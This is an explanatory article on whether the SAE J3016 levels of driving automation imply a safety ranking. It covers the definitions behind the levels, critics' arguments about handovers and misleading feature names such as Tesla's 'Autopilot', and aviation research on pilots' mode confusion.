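# Are levels of automation a safety ranking? Mode confusion, handovers and the case against a numbered scale

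## What do levels of automation classify?

A level of automation is a numbered category for how a person and a machine divide a task. Engineers have drawn up scales of these levels for undersea robots, aircraft and cars. The best known are the six SAE levels of driving automation, which run from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the machine can drive wherever a person could. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, defines them in document J3016.

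Critics object that numbering the levels makes each one seem safer than the one below it. They argue that much of the danger comes from people misjudging what the machine is doing at a given moment, and from control passing back and forth between person and machine. Whether they are right depends partly on what the levels classify, which is fairly narrow.

### From undersea robots to cars

The usual starting point is a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It sets out ten levels. At the bottom, the person makes every decision. Around the middle, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the top, the computer decides whether to do the job, does it, and tells the person only if it decides the person should know. The levels differ mainly in how much say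 the person keeps over a decision.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that one scale was too coarse, because a machine can do a lot of one part of a job and none of another. They split the work into four stages, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A weather radar, for example, gathers information almost without help, but the pilot chooses the route. An autopilot holds a heading that the pilot chose. Later researchers combined stages and levels into a single measure, the degree of automation, which rises when the machine does more of a stage or takes on later stages.

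Road vehicles got scales of their own in the early 2010s. The German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) defined five categories, from "driver only" to "full automation", in a study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation. In 2013 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, issued five levels numbered 0 to 4. SAE International's scale, issued in January 2014, largely adopted the German categories. It added a sixth at the top, for automation without limits on where it works, and renamed the ones below, so BASt's "full" automation became SAE's "high" automation, Level 4. The US regulator replaced its own levels with SAE's in 2016.

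The first edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), fully defined only the upper levels and outlined the lower ones as points of reference. Revisions completed the lower-level definitions. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the document's tenth anniversary, describes how it began as shared terminology for engineers and later came to include the human roles in driving automation.

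SAE International wrote the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which published a technically equivalent version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as PAS 22736. A successor to the SAE text now seems to be out. Nimonik, a reseller of standards, lists SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) as the current revision, dated September 20, 2026. The levels in that listing still run from 0 to 5, though the scope statement rewords Level 5 as automated driving under all conditions in which humans can drive. ISO's revision is taking longer. The German standards body DIN says the ISO/SAE revision project started in August 2023, and ISO had marked the 2021 specification for revision by the end of October 2025. In September 2026 the British standards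 body BSI still listed the 2021 ISO/SAE text as current and under review.

### The terms behind the numbers

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the five terms that the level definitions depend on.

The **dynamic driving task** is the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Choosing a destination, a route or a departure time is not part of it, so a navigation app that chooses a route automates none of the dynamic driving task.

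The **operational design domain** is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer designed a feature to work, such as road type, speed, weather, time of day and lane markings. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

**Fallback** is the response when the automation fails or leaves its operational design domain. A person can perform it by driving on or stopping the vehicle. A machine may be able to drive without being able to perform the fallback. The difference between Levels 3 and 4 is that from Level 4 up, the machine must be able to do both.

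A **request to intervene** is an alert from a Level 3 system that the user needs to take over. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after issuing it. A Level 4 system may sound an alert that seems identical to the person in the seat, for instance when a freeway is about to end, but SAE International does not count this as a request to intervene, because the vehicle does not need the person to respond. If the person is asleep, the vehicle handles the end of the freeway by itself.

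It then reaches a **minimal risk condition**, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights flashing or, in a worse case, stop in its lane.

### Five questions

With those terms in place, assigning a level comes down to five yes-or-no questions about a feature:

1. Does it control either steering or speed?
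2. Does it control both at the same time?
3. Does it also watch for objects and events and respond to them?
4. Does it also perform the fallback?
5. Does an operational design domain limit where and when it works?

A feature is at Level 0 if it fails the first question, Level 1 if it first fails at the second, Level 2 if at the third, and Level 3 if at the fourth. A feature that passes all four is at Level 4 if the answer to the fifth question is yes and at Level 5 if it is no.

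| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who handles failure (fallback) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | User, who must be ready to take over | Limited |
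| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The control in the first two questions has to be sustained, meaning that the system keeps it up between events as well as during them and reacts to what happens on the road. A car with only automatic emergency braking is at Level 0 because the system acts only for a moment. A car with only old-fashioned cruise control is also at Level 0 because the system holds a set speed regardless of the traffic ahead.

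The third question matters most to the person in the driver's seat because the answer determines whether they have to supervise the feature. Level 1 and 2 features detect some objects and events, but not all, so the driver has to supervise them throughout. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave General Motors' Super Cruise as an example in a 2021 interview with SAE International. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but it is still a Level 2 feature because it does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. A Level 3 user can stop supervising but has to stay receptive. SAE International illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can notice ringing without having monitored it.

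The steps between levels in the table differ in kind. Level 2 gives the machine a second control. Level 3 gives it the job of watching the road, and Level 4 makes it responsible when things go wrong. Level 5 adds no task and only removes the limits on where the feature works. The even spacing of the numbers therefore doesn't reflect the changes between levels, and SAE International itself describes the levels as names rather than ranks.

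A level also doesn't specify a feature's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. SAE International treats this domain and the division of roles as separate dimensions, and asks for both in an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build.

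Manufacturers assign a level according to what they designed the feature to do, not how well the feature or its user performs. SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could verify the assignment. Someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is still classified as the user who is ready to take over. A prototype that its maker intends for Level 4 is classified as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises every mile.

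The level can depend on what a person far from the vehicle does, even when a bystander would see no difference. Wendling gave the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The car is at Level 3 if someone in an operations centre steers it round the obstacle with a joystick, but at Level 4 if that person sends it instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre.

Wendling told her interviewers that J3016 is a convention that "could be other than it is", and an engineering standard "not really aimed at the general public". The latter description fits poorly with the 2021 text, whose guiding principles include usefulness to law, the media and public discourse. Her committee also published a simplified version for laypeople, which she said drew few complaints.

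### One car, five levels

A level applies to a feature, and only while that feature is engaged, though people speak of "a Level 3 car". SAE International defines a feature as a specific function of the automation, at one level and within one operational design domain where a domain applies, and a car can have several features.

The document's example is a vehicle with four features: adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway driving assistance at Level 2, a feature for freeway traffic jams at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. With all four switched off, the driver operates the vehicle at Level 0. The features may share much of their hardware and software, but from the user's perspective only one is engaged at a time, so the vehicle's level depends on which one is on.

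On a commute in this car, the driver leaves home at Level 0 and, on an open road, turns on adaptive cruise control, which keeps the gap to the car in front while the driver steers. On the freeway, the highway feature takes over the steering as well. The driver now has little to do with their hands and feet but must still watch the road and act without waiting for an alert. When traffic thickens, the driver engages the traffic-jam feature and may look away, as long as they would notice a request to intervene. When the jam clears, the feature is outside its operational design domain and issues that request. The driver takes over, drives to the garage and gets out, and the car parks itself.

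Over that trip the division of labour changed five times. The change from Level 2 to Level 3 is the least visible, because the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself at both levels. The rules allow a driver to read messages for a minute at Level 3, but doing so at Level 2 is neglecting the job of driving.

The car's **mode** changed each time. A mode is a state of a system that determines how it behaves and how it responds to a given input. For example, when the user asks for control back, a Level 3 feature has to disengage at once, but a Level 4 highway feature in a tight curve may keep control at first and release it gradually as the driver's steering shows that the driver has fully resumed driving.

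Modes and levels do not match one to one, though. SAE International describes another vehicle that has two Level 1 features, adaptive cruise control and lane centring. The driver steers when only adaptive cruise control is engaged, and controls speed when only lane centring is engaged. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the vehicle will drift out of its lane in the first case but not in the second, although both are Level 1. One feature can also pass through several modes without changing level. After a failure, a Level 4 system may slow down and restrict its manoeuvres while it looks for a place to stop, but it remains at Level 4 throughout.

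J3016 has no term for which feature is on at a given moment. Its first edition used "driving mode" for what is now called the operational design domain. SAE International has since advised against that usage as imprecise, but it has not defined "mode" in any other sense. The gap is understandable because J3016 classifies designs. But a driver can know what each of the six levels demands and still be wrong about which feature is on. Researchers call this mistake mode confusion, and they were studying it in airliner cockpits well before cars had numbered levels of automation.

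## Why do critics say the levels are not a ranking of safety?

Mode confusion is one part of a longer argument against numbered levels. Different critics stress different parts of it, but put together it runs as follows:

1. People read a numbered scale as a ranking of safety, so Level 3 sounds safer than Level 2.
2. People who use a system with several modes lose track of which one is active.
3. Returning control from the machine to a person is hazardous.
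4. Risk therefore need not fall as the level rises.

The claim that risk need not fall as the level of automation rises rests on mode confusion and handovers, and would hold even if nobody mistook the levels for a safety ranking. That misreading matters because buyers and legislators may act on it. The claim is also modest, since it would be true if a single step up the scale made driving more dangerous, even if every other step made it safer.

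Critics say that automation gives drivers new work, such as supervising the machine. The levels look like a safety ranking because each one up to Level 4 takes another task away from drivers, which should remove a source of mistakes. Later sections cover the evidence on mode confusion, handovers and crash risk. This section addresses the simpler questions of whether the levels are a ranking at all and whether people take them for one.

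### Names or ranks?

SAE International denies that the levels rank safety. Section 8.3 of the 2021 edition of J3016 describes them as "nominal, rather than ordinal". A nominal scale only names its categories, as bus route numbers do, while an ordinal scale also ranks them, as hurricane categories do. SAE International adds that the numbers do not indicate merit, technical sophistication or order of arrival on the market, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2 or 3.

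Section 8.1 rules out any judgement of how well a system performs. In its example, a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback is Level 3, not Level 4. SAE International warns against concluding that the feature is therefore "unsafe".

The rule in Section 8.2 lets a supervised prototype count as Level 4, even though its test driver does the same job as a Level 2 driver, with the same difficulties. The rule also keeps a feature designed for Level 5 at that level when it meets a road it cannot handle.

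Active safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, never raise a car's level under J3016, even though SAE International describes them as designed mainly for safety rather than comfort or convenience. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), submitted to a US House subcommittee, Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on automated vehicle safety, said that Level 2 features are a convenience and don't contribute to safety. He credited the documented improvements to other technology. Whether or not he is right about the crash figures, a Level 0 car can have excellent emergency braking while a Level 2 car has none.

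So the levels don't measure safety, but they do have an order. They rank how much of the driving the machine is responsible for and, at the top, how widely it can drive. SAE International's claim that they are merely names is only half convincing, because swapping Levels 2 and 4 would make nonsense of the five questions used to assign the levels.

The text supports this. Section 8.14 lists SAE International's changes to the earlier German categories, including distinctions that "provide for a step-wise progression through the levels". The names of the levels are also mostly words of degree, running from "no" through "partial", "conditional" and "high" to "full".

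SAE International's consumer chart strengthens the impression by setting the levels side by side, from 0 on the left to 5 on the right. It also divides them into "driver support" (Levels 0 to 2) and "automated driving" (Levels 3 to 5). This division is probably more useful to a driver than the numbers, because it marks where the duty to watch the road ends.

Carmakers and suppliers have started selling "Level 2+", a loose term for Level 2 features with extras such as hands-free driving. The plus sign makes sense only to someone who thinks of the levels as a ranking. SAE International rejects qualified and fractional levels, giving 2.5 and 4.7 as examples, because they blur who is responsible for what. A Level 2+ driver has the same duties as any other Level 2 driver.

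Even specialists describe the levels in terms close to the ranking by sophistication that section 8.3 disclaims. PAVE's *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, in which Koopman proposes a different scheme for public use, introduces the SAE levels with the remark that higher numbers indicate more capable technology. Lay readers can hardly be expected to avoid a description that one of the levels' best-informed critics uses.

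### What the critics object to

Brad Templeton, a consultant who worked on Google's early self-driving cars, objects mainly to the idea that the levels are a progression. In Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018), he argued that numbering the levels made a guess about the future look like a sequence. When the US regulator published its levels in 2013, the industry had not yet decided what to build, and its vehicles did not arrive in the order of the levels. By Templeton's account, the first vehicle on the market was a low-speed shuttle with no controls for its passengers, which would count as Level 4. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, came later and used entirely different technology. Most companies working on driverless cars made little use of existing driver assistance systems.

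Templeton thinks that the levels' apparent sequence does harm in two ways. Some drivers of a Level 2 car may pay less attention because they imagine they have "almost a robocar". Other people hear that a Tesla is a lower level of self-driving car and take the deaths of Tesla drivers as a sign that driverless cars are dangerous. This second effect fits poorly with the claim that people read the numbers as a safety ranking, because it makes the higher levels look worse. Templeton presents no data for either effect. He calls the role of the levels in the Tesla deaths "small, but real", and puts much of the blame for public confusion on carmakers.

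Critics also complain that the scale makes Level 5 look like the goal, though John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, said in 2018 that he was not sure the industry would ever reach it. Much of what makes automation safe also lies outside the vehicle. Trains on London's Victoria line have run automatically since 1968, and simple technology is enough because the tunnels keep almost everything else out of the way. Yet people tend to quote a level without the operational design domain, so Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and slow shuttles on their own track at Heathrow Airport have both been called "Level Four".

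Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga (2020) criticise the division of labour itself in *Unsafe At Any Level*. They had studied how people work with automation in aviation and military operations, and they saw a familiar mistake in Level 2, called leftover allocation. Engineers automate whatever the technology permits and leave the rest to the person, without checking whether the remaining tasks form a job that a person can do.

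At Level 2, the driver is left to watch for whatever the system misses, judge whether the system suits the road ahead, and take over the whole task at once when it doesn't. Canellas and Haga point out that engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep up monitoring for long periods. Drivers have too little to do for most of the trip, so they lose track of the situation and come to accept the machine's decisions without looking for signs that it is wrong. When they have to take over, they suddenly have too much to do. Their driving skills may also decline over the years.

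Critics compare the Level 2 driver to someone on a two-person team whose teammate has the only instructions. The teammate may stop at any time without notice, and the other person must then finish the assignment immediately and take all the blame if it fails. The analogy helps explain how moving up the scale could reduce safety, though it is a little unfair because a driver knows how to drive and can watch the road throughout. A Level 1 driver who still steers has to look where the car is going. A Level 2 driver has less work to do, but the remaining work may be harder to do well.

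Canellas and Haga also say that the levels focus on what the automation can do and neglect the person. Templeton's complaint is nearly the reverse, that the levels define a car by the role of the human, which he likens to defining the first cars by the role of the horse. J3016 lists the duties of both, so Canellas and Haga's objection is stronger if it is that J3016 lists them separately and includes very little about how the two should work together. Canellas and Haga report that Sheridan, who devised the 1978 scale with Verplank, wrote in 2018 that he had never meant levels of automation as a prescription for design. Sheridan gave the US regulator's vehicle categories as an example of levels that don't suit their context.

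Their critique addresses the 2018 edition of J3016, in which the Level 2 driver intervenes to maintain "safe operation of the vehicle". The 2021 edition drops the word "safe" from that phrase. The change fits SAE International's position that a level is not a judgement about safety, but it leaves the driver with the same tasks.

Koopman's criticism is easier to defend than a blanket claim that Level 2 is unsafe. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), he accepted that J3016 is not a safety standard and isn't presented as one. He argued that a Level 2 or Level 3 vehicle might be safe, but is unlikely to be if it meets only J3016's minimum requirements for its level. A safe car and a dangerous one can therefore have the same level. Ranking the levels by safety would ignore such differences within a level, which may be larger than the differences between levels.

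Koopman also defends J3016 against misreadings. His *SAE J3016 User Guide* explains the document and corrects myths about it. In the introduction, he warns that much of what people say about J3016 is inaccurate or wrong. He thinks these errors matter most in regulations and other standards. He asks writers to report what J3016 contains, not what they would like it to contain or what would be best for safety.

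### Twenty changes in one car

A level describes who steers and who watches the road. Much of the danger that concerns critics arises when those roles change.

The number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of modes. A car with *n* modes could have up to *n*(*n* − 1) changes, because it could go from each mode to any of the other *n* − 1. This counts the change from A to B separately from the change from B to A, because the two affect the driver differently. A driver who hands over to a traffic-jam feature gains some free time, but a driver who takes over from it has to work out what is happening on the road.

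SAE International's example car has four features. If each feature counts as one mode and manual driving as another, the car has five modes and up to 5 × 4 = 20 changes between them. The commute described earlier used five of those changes. A fifth feature would raise the limit to 6 × 5 = 30. Some changes never happen in practice, such as the traffic-jam feature handing over directly to valet parking in the middle of a freeway.

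The number of possible mode changes depends on how many modes a vehicle has, not on its level. A driverless shuttle without controls for a driver may have a single driving mode and therefore no changes, while the four-feature car has up to 20. Both can truthfully advertise a Level 4 feature, the shuttle for its whole route and the car for parking. However, the number of changes doesn't measure risk, because one badly signalled change on a fast road may be worse than 20 clear ones.

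J3016 doesn't ignore these moments. SAE International assigns duties to both sides:

| Level of the engaged feature | What the person must do | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Decide when to turn the feature on and off, and take over the whole driving task immediately whenever necessary | Disengage immediately when the driver asks |
| 3 | Respond "in a timely manner" to a request to intervene or to an evident vehicle failure | Issue a "timely" request, keep driving for "an appropriate time" after it, and disengage immediately if the user asks |
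| 4 and 5 | Nothing, though a person who wants to drive may ask for control | Bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition if necessary, and otherwise disengage only once a driver is driving |

Canellas and Haga are right to complain that the levels don't describe how to support a person during a takeover, though J3016 does specify who must act. It also words those duties loosely. SAE International sets no exact warning time for Level 3 and doesn't specify what the alert should look or sound like. It also doesn't require a display that shows which feature is on. A Level 2 feature need not stop a driver from using it outside its operational design domain, whereas features from Level 3 up must enforce their own limits.

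The largest gap is at Level 3, when the user fails to respond to a request to intervene. SAE International notes that a car may then stop in its lane and switch on its hazard lights, but it treats this as a "failure mitigation strategy" outside the taxonomy. Level 3 cars may differ in whether they have such a strategy, and if the user has fallen asleep, that difference could matter more than anything in the definition of the level.

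Comparing two cars by level alone does not show how well either handles a takeover. SAE International can fairly answer that a classification should not include design requirements, which regulators and other standards can supply.

### How people read names and numbers

Whether the public sees a safety ranking in the levels is a question for surveys. The available studies approach it indirectly.

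In *Levels of driving automation from a user's perspective* (2020), 247 people read short descriptions of 20 driving functions and rated how automated each was, from 1 to 7. The researchers used principal component analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, and found three groups. They interpreted these as three levels of automation in people's minds, rather than five or six. *Constructing a mental model of automation levels* describes a smaller study that also found three, in which 25 people sorted cards about driving automation into their own categories.

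Sorting six levels into three groups loses some of the distinctions between them. If people merge two levels that give the driver different duties, they may carry habits from one into the other. The studies don't establish that people rank automation unprompted, because in the larger study the researchers supplied the rating scale. The researchers also asked how automated a function was, not how safe it was.

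Research on the names of features gives more direct evidence on safety. In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone. *What's in a name* (Teoh, 2020) reports the results. Interviewers asked each driver about two systems, chosen at random from five Level 2 systems on the market. Drivers heard only the systems' names, not the makes of car or any description of what the systems did, according to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get 'Confused' by Vehicle Automation Technology*. They said which behaviours would be safe while each system was on.

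Drivers who heard Tesla's name, "Autopilot", were the most likely to consider each behaviour in the survey safe. About 48% of them thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, according to AASHTO Journal. For taking a nap, the figures were 6% and 3%. Answers for the other four names differed much less from one another.

By contrast, only 27% thought hands-off driving would be safe with Cadillac's Super Cruise, although it is the one system designed for hands-off use (Autoblog, 2019). Drivers who judge a system by its name can be too cautious as well as too trusting.

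All five systems were at the same level, so the differences came from their names. The survey measured opinions, though, and few of the drivers had ever used such a system. An owner who has driven with Autopilot for a month, read the manual and heard the car's warnings may judge it differently. Teoh concluded that a name can't teach drivers how to use a system but is one of the things they learn from.

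The survey is better evidence against carmakers' marketing than against J3016. The drivers heard no level numbers, so the survey can't show how they would have interpreted them. It does suggest that a correct level in a technical document does little to protect drivers from a misleading name.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to two of Tesla's names, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to the marketing claim that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found both names misleading. The department adopted that finding in December, according to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

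In a passage quoted by the Daily Dot, the judge reasoned that a reasonable consumer would probably expect a car with Full Self-Driving Capability to travel safely without a person's constant, undivided attention. That belief was wrong both technologically and legally. The judge also wrote that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026).

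The judge proposed to suspend Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla stopped using that name in its California marketing, and the department confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that neither suspension would apply. The company had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

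Tesla is contesting the ruling. In a complaint dated February 13, 2026, it argued that the department had never proved that consumers were misled, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The objection has some force as a point about evidence, since a judge's view of what a reasonable consumer would believe doesn't measure what actual consumers believe. The IIHS survey comes closer to measuring that, at least for "Autopilot".

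In a separate case, a federal appeals court on October 16, 2026 threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California pursue class action claims over the company's self-driving marketing, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The decision concerned whether customers could sue as a group and did not affect the department's ruling.

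### Is misuse the taxonomy's fault?

The main reply to the critics is that a taxonomy is not to blame when people misuse it, and much of the evidence fits that reply. SAE International says the levels are not a ranking and rejects labels like "Level 2+". It also advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for quite different arrangements, including some in which the machine does only part of the driving. A company that sells a supervised feature as "Full Self-Driving" is ignoring J3016.

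Koopman notes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the line between supervised Level 2 systems and driverless Level 4 ones. They would have the same incentive under any new set of categories. J3016 at least gives regulators and journalists precise terms for describing what a feature with an inflated name does.

But the reply treats J3016 as a vocabulary only for engineers, while SAE International lists public discourse among the standard's uses and writes in section 8.2 that potential users learn from a level how they and the feature will divide the driving. It is therefore fair to judge the levels by what users understand from them. Koopman (2021) argues that any scheme for consumers has to be clear from a single picture, and that J3016 can't be. He has proposed an alternative organized by the driver's responsibilities.

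The misreading was also predictable. In 2012, two years before the first edition of J3016, the US Defense Science Board warned that people often misinterpret levels of autonomy as steps of increasing difficulty, and assume that a vehicle operates at only one of them. Templeton writes on Robohub that SAE International added its statement about ordering to the second edition partly at his urging. He called the addition "very good, but not enough". The committee kept the numbers although it knew by then how people read them. It had reason to, since laws and contracts had begun to refer to the levels and renumbering would have caused confusion too. Still, a disclaimer deep in a technical document does little to correct the impression people get from a glance at the numbers.

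The supervised prototype is the hardest case for the reply, because here a misleading impression comes from applying J3016 correctly. A company that describes its test car as Level 4 is following section 8.2 exactly, yet a reader might naturally, but wrongly, conclude that the car doesn't need its test driver.

The reply therefore works for "Autopilot" and "Level 2+" but not for the prototype. The claim that people read the levels as a safety ranking is also too strong. The scale does have an order, and even specialists describe it as a ladder of capability. But nobody asked the 247 raters or the 2,005 drivers which numbered level they thought was safest, and Templeton's own account includes people who trust the higher levels less. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the numbers look like progress. We still largely have to infer how far people take progress to mean safety.

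## What did aviation learn about mode confusion and ranked levels?

Critics of numbered levels argue that people lose track of which mode a machine is in. Researchers have studied this problem closely among airline pilots, who in the 1980s began flying aircraft whose computers could follow a planned route almost from takeoff to landing. Several airlines also ranked their cockpit automation by level in their instructions to pilots, but later dropped the ranking.

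### Modes that change by themselves

A mode error is an action that suits the mode the user believes is active but not the actual one, such as typing a password without noticing that caps lock is on. According to the psychologist Donald Norman, a design produces such errors when it gives the same action different effects in different modes. The early research dealt with word processors and other simple programs, which change mode only when the user does something. Users of these programs usually notice the mistake quickly.

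That account is too narrow for an airliner, as Sarter and Woods (1993) argued in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, drawing on their research for NASA. They studied the flight management system, the computer that helps pilots navigate and can direct the autopilot and engines. Pilots can type in a whole route, or use a separate panel to dial in a single target, such as an altitude. Abbreviations on one of the main displays show which modes are active.

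Some of these modes change without a pilot's command. When the aircraft reaches its target altitude, the system switches from a climb mode to one that holds that altitude. It may also switch modes to protect the aircraft. For instance, if a pilot selects a fixed rate of climb so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the system switches to a mode that holds the speed and lets the rate of climb vary. The aircraft may then climb at a very different rate although nobody has touched a control.

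A word processor's user makes a mode error by pressing a key, but a pilot can also make one by doing nothing, because the aircraft carries on in a mode the pilot hasn't noticed. The consequences may not show for a long time. Pilots therefore need what Sarter and Woods call mode awareness, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

The crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990 involved a mode change of this kind. In Sarter and Woods's account, the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude and had begun to level off when the pilot selected a lower altitude. Normally the pilot would also have had to pull a knob to start a descent, but during levelling off the selection alone activated "open descent", a mode in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by descending. The pilot probably didn't expect a mode change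 and so didn't look for one. The crew noticed the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

### What airline pilots missed

Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, asking what surprised them. The 135 replies included 28 reports of mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, and 38 of trouble with the logic the system uses to plan and fly a descent. Because only 15% of the pilots replied, the survey is better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how common they are. The researchers also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft. The crews soon mastered routine procedures, but late in their training many still had trouble with complex or unfamiliar situations.

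In an experiment based on these difficulties, twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown computerised cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played both the co-pilot and air traffic control. During the flight, the pilots dealt with changes of plan and a failure, and answered questions about what they would do or expected to see.

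| Task | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Routine work, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern | Fewer than 6 had any difficulty |
| Describe how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 included the step of disconnecting the autothrottle without a prompt |
| Predict the two main mode indications during the takeoff run | 5 named both, 12 named one and 3 named neither |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |
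| Leave the automatic approach mode after it has locked on to the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three ways and 7 knew none |

The abandoned takeoff is the clearest case of a hidden mode. The autothrottle, which sets engine power, moves the throttles to takeoff thrust at the start of the takeoff run. If the pilot pulls them back below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes them forward again, so a pilot who wants to stop has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the thrust and brake, but didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked about it, three of them realised that they had missed a step, and two suggested holding the throttles back by hand. Four pilots gave the right answer, but one of them did so because he thought disconnecting the autothrottle was standard procedure, and he didn't know what would happen if he left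 it connected.

In another test, the simulator cut off the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The display showed this only by removing some symbols. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time them precisely.

These numbers aren't error rates for ordinary flights, because the researchers built the scenario around known weak points and the pilots were volunteers from one airline. Several of the tests also measured knowledge more than mode confusion. A pilot who can't recall the altitude at which a mode becomes available may still notice when its indication appears. The experiment does show that experienced pilots could use the system daily and still have large gaps in their understanding of it. After the flight, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Such gaps persist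 partly because the situations that expose them are rare.

Experience helped prevent some errors. After entering a new target, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode to reach it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

Experienced pilots also varied the amount of automation they used. When pilots had to join a new course quickly at low altitude, 93% of the experienced ones chose the simpler controls on the panel, while 83% of the trainees started programming the computer. When both groups had to make an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 79% of the experienced pilots programmed the computer because they had time, and 83% of the trainees used the panel. Sarter and Woods concluded that trainees tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the situation, but the trainees' use of the panel during the descent doesn't fit that conclusion. The experienced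 pilots' choices suggest that no level was best throughout a flight.

Sarter and Woods also question the usual focus on the change from automatic to manual control. In their studies, pilots often had difficulty moving between intermediate levels of automation, because each move could change which targets and modes were active. Pilots made most of these moves during climb and descent, when they were already busy.

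### Comparing the machine with the user's idea of it

Observers find the mode confusions that occur while they are watching. Designers can also look for them on paper by drawing one diagram of the states the machine can be in and another of the states the user believes it can be in. They then apply the same inputs to both and look for a point where the two no longer match.

Asaf Degani, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, used the cruise control of a car as an example in his book *Taming HAL* (2004). A simplified version, with speeds added for illustration, needs only three machine states:

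- **Off:** the car follows the accelerator pedal.
- **Holding:** the cruise control keeps the car at a stored speed.
- **Overridden:** the driver is pressing the accelerator to go faster than the stored speed. The car follows the pedal, but the cruise control remains engaged.

Suppose the driver knows about only the first two states and thinks that pressing the accelerator switches the cruise control off, as braking does. On a freeway trip, the two diagrams then develop like this:

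| Driver's action | Actual state | State the driver believes in |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the cruise control at 50 mph | Holding | Holding |
| Presses the accelerator and speeds up to 65 mph | Overridden | Off |
| Lifts their foot on an exit ramp | Overridden until the car slows to 50 mph, then holding | Off |

The disagreement begins when the driver presses the accelerator, but it has no visible effect until they lift their foot, because the car follows the pedal in both states while it is pressed. The driver then expects the car to keep slowing down, but at 50 mph the cruise control starts applying power to hold that speed, on a ramp that may be safe only at 30.

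An analyst can search for such cases systematically by listing every pair of actual and believed states that can be reached. The analyst starts from a matching pair, such as off and off, tries every possible input, and repeats this for each new pair until no new ones appear. The search is short, since three machine states and two believed states give at most 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. Any mismatched pair on the list is a possible mode confusion.

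The driver's idea of the machine can safely be simpler than the machine. A driver who slows down only by braking doesn't need to distinguish "holding" from "overridden", because braking switches off the cruise control in both states. The simplification becomes dangerous when it merges two states in which the machine responds differently to an input the driver may use. Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann had already published a formal version of this comparison in 2002, as a test of whether a display and a manual give users enough information to operate a machine correctly.

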